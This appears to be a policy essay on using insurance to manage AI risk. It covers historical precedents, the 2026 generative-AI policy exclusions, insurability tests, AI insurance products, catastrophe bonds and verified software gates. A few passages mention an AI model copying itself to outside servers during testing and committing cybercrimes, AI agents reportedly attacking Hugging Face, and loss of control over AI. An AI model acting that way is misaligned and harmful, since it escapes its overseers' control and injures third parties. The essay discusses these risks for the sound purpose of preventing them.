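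In 2001, Texas made oil and gas drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared small drillers, which could escape large claims through bankruptcy, with large ones, which had more to lose. After the law took effect, small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market.

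This is strong evidence, because better technology or stricter enforcement would probably have affected large drillers too. Part of the improvement came from driving out bad companies rather than making them careful. The law also did not solve every problem that bankruptcy causes. The Texas Tribune's *Low-producing oil wells cause headaches for Texas landowners* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, which are unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business.

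### What a proof adds to the price

Suppose a bank wants to insure an automated payment system against a $100 million loss. A proof shows that the chance of this loss is at most one in a million a year, as long as its assumptions hold. The assumptions might be that nobody can get around the gate and that the card company enforces its limits. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that an assumption fails and the loss follows. The expected loss, in dollars a year, is about

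$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right) = 100 + 100{,}000.$$

The assumptions account for 99.9% of the cost. A proof that lowered the proven risk to one in ten million would save $90 a year, while tests and repairs that halved the chance of a false assumption would save $50,000. An insurer that understood this would spend far more on inspecting the bank than on studying the proof.

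The proof is still valuable. If the same system had a 1% chance of the loss without the proof, cover would cost about $1 million a year, so the proof would save the bank roughly $900,000. But the proof can't provide the figure of one in a thousand. The insurer would have to get it from inspections, attacks by hired testers and claims on similar systems.

Shared assumptions make this harder. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 such systems. If their assumptions fail independently, it can expect about one claim a year, or $100 million, and can plan for that. If all 1,000 rely on the same proof checker and the main danger is a bug in it, the average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer faces a one in a thousand chance of losing $100 billion at once in any year. Few insurers could survive that loss, so insurers would have good reason to ask customers to use different checkers.

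### Steam boilers

Boiler insurers built their business on inspection. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s, with 209 deaths, to 483 in the 1860s, with 710 deaths. Parliament regulated boilers on passenger ships and trains but did not set up regular inspection for those in factories, so private organisations began inspecting them. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in the mid-1850s, employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers (Science Museum Group, *Manchester Steam Users Association*). In 1859 another company began to sell inspection together with insurance, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866.

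In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums. Boiler inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, and slightly more than a tenth of the defects found over the previous decade were dangerous. Fitch reported that careful inspection lowered insurers' losses and that skimping on it risked raising them.

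Insurers also shaped the rules. The Hartford company wrote its own construction standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, according to the National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors. An insurance engineer later sat on the committee that wrote the national boiler code.

It is much less clear how many explosions the insurers prevented. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported at the time that the Hartford company had recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the United States in 1880, 14 years after it opened. More than 2,000 boilers exploded over the next ten years, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Voluntary insurance therefore left a large problem unsolved, though these totals don't show that inspection failed, because they include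 uninsured boilers and industry was installing more boilers all the time.

The insurers' own figures should also be read with caution. In 1869 the Hartford company reported slight damage to just one of its 2,500 boilers in a month, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. But the United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890 and roughly 200 explosions a year. At that rate, 2,500 boilers would have only about five explosions a year, so one such month proves little. Owners who paid for inspection may also have been more careful to begin with.

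Some insurers neglected inspection. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive, describes a boiler in Halifax, England, that exploded after more than four years without an internal examination, although its owner had insured it since 1871. Legal rules could also work without insurance. Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, but Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions after a federal commission took control of their design, construction and inspection.

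Safety rules for factory boilers became compulsory after a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killing 58 people. The public outcry led engineers to draft rules that the state legislature endorsed. A national code followed in 1914, though some manufacturers and railway managers fought it. Insurers had by then spent decades learning what made boilers fail, but only a law could bind owners who did not want insurance.

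### Tankers, reactors and self-driving cars

An insurer's refusal can be effective when cover is a condition of doing business, as it is for oil tankers. An international convention requires ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo to have insurance against pollution claims, and member countries must enforce this at their ports. CSIS reports that nearly all major oil terminals require liability cover before a tanker may dock. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. The insurers withdrew for political reasons, so the episode doesn't show that insurance prevents spills. But governments could do something similar with AI by requiring data centres to ask for proof of insurance before they run a powerful model.

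Nuclear power comes closer to the AI problem, because an accident could cost far more than any operator is worth. Private insurers at first refused to cover reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to hold insurance and limited their total liability. Today each American site carries about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The limit protects operators from liability above that total, which weakens their incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

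Nuclear insurers estimated risk surprisingly well. In the 1970s they expected one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but government inspectors and the industry's safety body were pressing for improvements at the same time, and their effects are hard to separate.

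Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses compulsory insurance mainly to get victims paid quickly. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer may refuse to compensate an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but it still has to pay other victims, and can seek that money from the owner. This is a useful model for AI insurance, because a condition that released the insurer entirely would leave victims without insurance money when the customer was careless. Britain's full scheme for authorising self-driving cars is not yet in force, so there is no real record of whether the Act makes cars safer.

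### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the precedent most like AI, and also the least encouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk in more than two decades.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because the law did not require companies to report most of them and companies preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

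Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed technical details such as how a company had configured its encryption. An insurer that assessed customers more thoroughly risked losing them to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less.

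Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks by providing lawyers to manage the investigations. The lawyers sometimes kept findings out of the record in case somebody sued. This reduced the damages a company might have to pay but didn't make the next attack less likely.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be pricing the total risk reasonably well. Even a crude premium based on a company's size makes risky activity more expensive.

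Profit is weak evidence of safety, because an insurer can make money by charging enough to cover many attacks. The shared requirements are better evidence, although they do not show how many attacks insurers prevented. Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about the market's first two decades, and Trout may be right that the market has started to change.

Proof certificates would solve only some of these problems. A proof about a gate's actual code and settings would be much more informative than a ticked box, and checking it would not annoy the customer. But it would not supply the missing data on how often assumptions fail, and the risk of those failures accounted for almost the entire premium in the payment example. Schwarcz and Wolff favour laws that make AI companies report incidents, and those reports would help an insurer estimate the failure rate.

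### When insurance reduces harm

Trout brings these mixed results together by asking whether companies already have too little reason to be careful and, if so, whether the insurer is well placed to correct that.

A company whose product injures its customers may lose sales, so it has some reason to be careful even without insurance. It has much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that harms strangers, such as Trout's example of an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. Developers are also less careful because they are racing for market share, they may expect the government to rescue them, their safety research also benefits competitors, and optimistic founders tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

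Whether an insurer can reduce harm depends on the risk and the market. An insurer with a large sum at stake on one customer will study that customer closely, but doing the same for thousands of small customers would cost too much. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. Studies of pollution cover fit this pattern, as insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution.

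Liability rules also affect the standards insurers want. If courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive, because the insurer pays whether or not the company met the standard.

Trout concludes that a badly designed insurance requirement for AI would achieve almost nothing, and recommends a narrow one with high limits.

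| | Weak requirement | Trout's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few of the most advanced developers |
| Harm | A wide variety, including many small losses | Specific catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for threats such as failures of critical infrastructure or biological weapons |
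| Insurer | Any, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong and independent of the developer |

Without the ban on subsidiaries, the largest technology companies could meet the requirement by insuring themselves, which would add no outside scrutiny.

Insurers would probably not sell this much cover voluntarily. People in the industry told Trout that a few insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit. Trout would therefore encourage AI developers to form a mutual and, if they did not, have the government force insurers into a joint pool. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up cash in advance and receive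 regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined catastrophe happened.

Even $2 billion of cover may be too little. In the example of the $20 billion disaster, it would persuade the company to buy an equally effective precaution only if the precaution cost less than $15 million a year. That is three times what the company would pay without insurance, but far less than the $100 million the precaution is worth to society. For a disaster that killed a million people, no plausible policy would be large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for such uninsurable risks, because ordinary liability stops deterring a company once the damages would bankrupt it.

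Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that sells insurance for AI agents and could gain from laws that increase demand for AI cover. But Trout did the research before joining, without money from AIUC, and the recommended scheme would give the biggest risks to a mutual or an industry pool. The framework is also more credible because it explains failures as well as successes. Its main weakness is a lack of evidence from AI itself. The case for compulsory cover rests on industries such as oil and nuclear power, where inspectors knew far better what a safe operation looked like.

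Nobody can prove that a language model is safe for every prompt, so an insurer that required such a proof from AI developers would in effect be refusing to cover them. It could reasonably ask instead for a proof about the software that confines a model during testing, together with regular attempts by outsiders to break the proof's assumptions. A mutual insurer could pay for this proof once and share it among its members, which would spread the cost and remove the worry that a competitor would benefit for free.

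## Which AI risks insurers cover and exclude

People call an AI risk uninsurable when no insurer will cover it, when standard policies exclude it, or when the law forbids insurers from covering it. A builder whose ordinary policy excludes AI may be able to buy a special one, but a developer is unlikely to find an insurer that will sell $20 billion of catastrophe cover. Legal bans mostly concern deliberate wrongdoing, since many countries do not let people insure against the cost of their own crimes. A legislature could also forbid insurers from covering uncertified AI, which would keep that AI out of any activity where insurance is compulsory. The largest change in 2026 was in standard policies.

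### The exclusions of January 2026

Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). General liability policies pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Most American insurers base theirs on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company owned by the data firm Verisk and unrelated to the international standards body with the same initials. The company introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI in January 2026.

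The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. "Responses" is vague, and a court might have to decide whether it includes the signal a trained camera system sends to stop a saw.

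The exclusion only requires that the loss arise out of generative AI, however small a part the AI played. If a builder uses AI for just one estimate on a job and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, as a researcher explains in Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed even broader wording, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that someone suing a business could make it lose its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

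Other kinds of policy may still pay. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says, for example, that cyber or property insurance might cover a logistics platform failure that disrupts a supply chain. But insurers are adding exclusions to some of these policies too, including the professional liability policies that cover mistakes in a company's services. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

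### From a filing to a policy

An exclusion affects a customer only after the insurer has filed it with the state, the state has allowed it, and the insurer has added it to that customer's policy, usually at renewal. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions.

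Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of them (58%) were in force, up from none in mid-2025. These records show that an insurer may use an exclusion, but not how many policies contain one. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records without changing any policy. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), is a stronger claim, but the article's figure is the same count of filings.

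AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) thinks the filings will probably be followed by wider use of exclusions, though nobody may know how wide until renewals come in. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked theirs.

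CSIS also cites a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance, in which about 80% of the combinations are excluded. This is weak evidence that insurers are retreating from AI risks. The table counts combinations such as patent infringement under an employment policy, which insurers would not normally cover even without AI. It is also based on a 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Aon, so it does not reflect exclusions introduced in 2026.

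Insurers have some reason to worry, because American lawsuits about generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, though from a low number, according to figures CSIS cites. But not every lawsuit leads to a paid claim, and John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described claims so far as "very limited" in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. He warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh has a commercial reason to oppose exclusions, since brokers earn money by arranging cover, but its argument is sensible because AI becomes harder to separate from the other causes of a loss as businesses use it in more of their work.

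### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI and judged that it does not meet three of them under traditional insurance models.

CSIS gives two different accounts of the result. In its summary, it says that AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five, leaving one that poses little difficulty. In its list of findings, it says that AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and it lists loss frequency, not average loss, among the failures. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association's own summary, names maximum possible loss, average loss and hidden information as the three that stand out. CSIS's summary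 therefore seems correct, at least about the failures.

The table adds what a proof certificate could do about each problem.

| Criterion | Problem with generative AI | What a proof certificate could do |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic tests, nobody can tell whether failures are random | Rule out some failures that an attacker could cause on purpose |
| Maximum possible loss (failed) | One fault could disrupt many businesses | Limit the loss from one system, but not stop a shared model from failing |
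| Average loss (failed) | Single incidents can be very expensive | Limit losses of the kind the proof covers |
| Loss frequency | There are few past claims, and uses vary widely | Very little, since the proof does not show how often its assumptions fail |
| Hidden information (failed) | Insurers cannot see how customers use and control AI | Show that particular software has the proved property |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which small businesses may be unable to pay | Lower the price for a few well-defined systems |
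| Acceptable limits on cover | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts | Justify more cover where the proof limits the loss |
| Public policy | AI can produce harmful or biased content | Nothing |
| Legal permissibility | Laws on copyright, liability and AI are changing | Nothing |

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate, and some of the evidence for them is mixed. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed because its chatbot gave a false answer, the $25 million criminals took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all three to systems that confidently generate false content, but the deepfake worked as the criminals intended, and the copyright case was about how Anthropic obtained books. An insurer could cover mistakes, fraud and copyright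 separately, and the losses within each group would vary less.

Certificates would help most when insurers cannot tell safe companies from risky ones. Suppose 100 companies each run an AI agent that could cause a $10 million loss. Half have a 1% chance of this each year and half have a 5% chance, so fair premiums would be $100,000 and $500,000. An insurer that doesn't know which companies are which has to charge everyone about $300,000. That is three times the fair premium for the safer companies, so many would leave. The insurer's remaining customers would be mostly risky, and it would have to raise its price towards $500,000. This problem, called adverse selection, can leave safe companies with no cover worth buying. If certificates and inspections showed which companies had a reliable gate, the insurer could offer those companies a price near $100,000.

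In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, companies that had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested in buying cover, which suggests that riskier companies are more likely to seek it.

However, a certificate describes only the software it covers, so an insurer would not learn from it that employees in another department had started using a chatbot to write contracts. CSIS reports that in a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI at all.

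A certificate also could not stop one model from failing many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the AI insurance start-up AIUC. As with a shared proof checker, one failure could lead to many simultaneous claims. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and an update makes the model they all use give dangerous advice, the insurer could owe $10 billion.

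Verified gates could reduce this where the harm has to pass through a gate, but they would do nothing about the dangerous advice. If each of the 10,000 businesses had a gate that capped payments at $50,000, a faulty model could cost them at most $500 million in total payments.

### What insurers will cover, and on what evidence

A small market sells cover that names AI explicitly. The table shows three of the products.

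| Seller | What it pays for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | An audit certificate under its AIUC-1 standard, with outside tests every three months |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model makes errors, invents facts or breaks regulations | An assessment of the model's quality |
| Munich Re | Losses when a model performs worse than agreed | A review by experts, and the model's measured error rate |

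AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer and Armilla up to $25 million. Armilla sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market, which carry the risk. A seller that does not bear the losses has less reason to be strict about whom it covers, although the insurers can stop working with it if claims are too high.

Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC put explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL added cover to its cyber policies for problems such as poisoned training data, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that just uses ChatGPT may not qualify. Beazley's underwriters now ask customers a structured set of questions about how they control AI before agreeing to cover them.

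Rosanes notes that no "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under that state's rules) fills the gap left by the new exclusions. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies.

Munich Re's method is the easiest to compare with a proof. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for the model's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse, without anyone having to sue first. Suppose a lender's AI tool is supposed to misjudge at most 2% of mortgage applications, and each mistake costs $500. If the tool misjudges 3% of 10,000 applications, it makes 100 more mistakes than agreed, and the policy might pay $50,000.

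For this policy, Munich Re needs a good estimate of how often the tool fails on typical applications. A proof covering every possible application would be far harder to get and would barely change the price, because most possible inputs never occur. Insurers can therefore cover many neural networks that nobody can verify. An average failure rate is much less useful when attackers choose the inputs, as they would with an agent that makes payments. For such an agent, a proof that its gate blocks every payment over the limit would be more valuable than a low error rate in tests.

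A proof could fit into the way insurers already set prices. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores and adjust premiums for a system's safeguards and the standards the customer has met. A verified gate is a safeguard, so an insurer could lower the premium for it without requiring a proof about the model. The insurer would still have to test the proof's assumptions, whose failure accounted for nearly all of the expected loss in the earlier bank payment example.

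It is unclear whether this market will grow fast enough. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. It wants governments to speed this up by collecting data on incidents and licensing independent verification organisations. Fathom, which promotes those organisations, sponsored the CSIS research.

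Insurers are selling the new products without government help, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's view for ordinary business losses. This is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, for which $50 million of cover is trivial.

### What the leading developers hold

According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, from its own funds. An Aon executive said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that build AI models.

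Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that its customer owns. A captive can set money aside for claims and may buy further cover from reinsurers. Without reinsurance, the developer is insuring itself.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a business pays $60,000 a year and a faulty answer costs it $5 million, it could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI and several competitors make an exception for copyright claims, which they promise to protect customers against. A customer whose own insurance excludes AI has to bear almost all of any other large loss itself.

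These caps do not bind people who never signed the contract. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for defences that others could use. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. A victim's own cyber policy may not help, because coverage under some policies depends on the definition of a "user", and an AI agent may not count as one.

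### How to pay for a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of insurance by 2030 if insurers share data and develop common standards. For disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control over AI, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

AI developers who formed a mutual insurer would have a reason to care about one another's safety, as nuclear operators do. But the few leading developers would make a very small pool, and because they compete, they may not want to reveal how their systems work. A disaster at one company could also reduce the value of the others just when they had to help pay for it.

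Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers estimates what they would cost. Let $L$ be the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year, and let $m$ be the multiple of $L$ that they want as a reward for the risk. The developer would pay them

$$L + mL$$

each year as a share of the money they put up. With $L$ at 2% and $m$ between 4 and 6, this comes to 10 to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

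The estimate of $L$ is largely a guess. If investors thought the expected loss was 5% a year and wanted a multiple of 5, the yearly payment would rise to 30%, and the same $50 million would buy only about $167 million of cover. An AI disaster would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so investors who owned both the bonds and the shares would lose money on both. AI Frontiers suggests that these investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It expects the bond market to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators require the bonds and confidence grows.

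Each bond needs a precise rule for when investors lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but somebody has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe, which is much like writing a specification. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which the money moves into a protected account when the event occurs and a court later decides whether to release it.

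Developers would pay less if they scored well on an independent safety index. A proof that a model cannot leave its test environment could improve a developer's score, provided the people who ran the index checked the proof's assumptions.

Even $5 billion of insurance would cover only a quarter of a $20 billion disaster. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare a backstop similar to the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear power. It describes a version from Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would pay next. If the fund held $15 billion, a $20 billion disaster would exhaust both, and the government would pay the remaining $4.5 billion.

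The order of these layers matters because if the government paid first, developers and insurers would have less to lose and less reason to prevent the disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that the American scheme for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard.

AI would be harder to include in such a scheme than nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses have connected AI models to millions of processes. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in claims.

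### Why excluding all AI gives no reward for a certificate

A policy that excludes every loss arising out of generative AI gives a customer with a verified gate the same cover as one with no safeguards. Human checks make no difference either. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes a case in which an error in an AI-assisted drawing contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing.

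The exclusion could favour unverified software. Suppose an AI system writes the program that stops a saw, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets its specification. If a sensor fails and the saw injures someone, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, because the form's definition of that term includes systems that create code. The exclusion would not apply if a person had written the program without any proof.

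Under a blanket AI exclusion, a large company might still buy a proof to avoid losses that it would have to cover itself. A company with too few assets to pay a court judgment has much less reason to buy one, and its insurer has no stake in persuading it.

Insurers could instead exclude AI unless it has a suitable certificate. Suppose a supplier could earn $200,000 a year from a bank that requires insurance for the supplier's payment agent. Under a blanket exclusion, a certificate would not help the supplier get the contract. If the insurer made an exception for certified gates, the supplier would gain $140,000 a year by getting certified, assuming the certificate and premium together cost $60,000 a year. Uncertified payment agents would be uninsurable under that policy even if no law banned them.

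As with a legal safe harbour, the insurer would have to specify which property the proof must establish. It would also need staff who could judge the proof's assumptions, which is expensive if only a few customers have certificates. A blanket exclusion is much simpler and protects the insurer from the failure of a widely used model. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures at model suppliers but explicitly cover other AI risks. An insurer could then reward a customer for a verified gate without risking claims from thousands of customers at once because of one faulty model.
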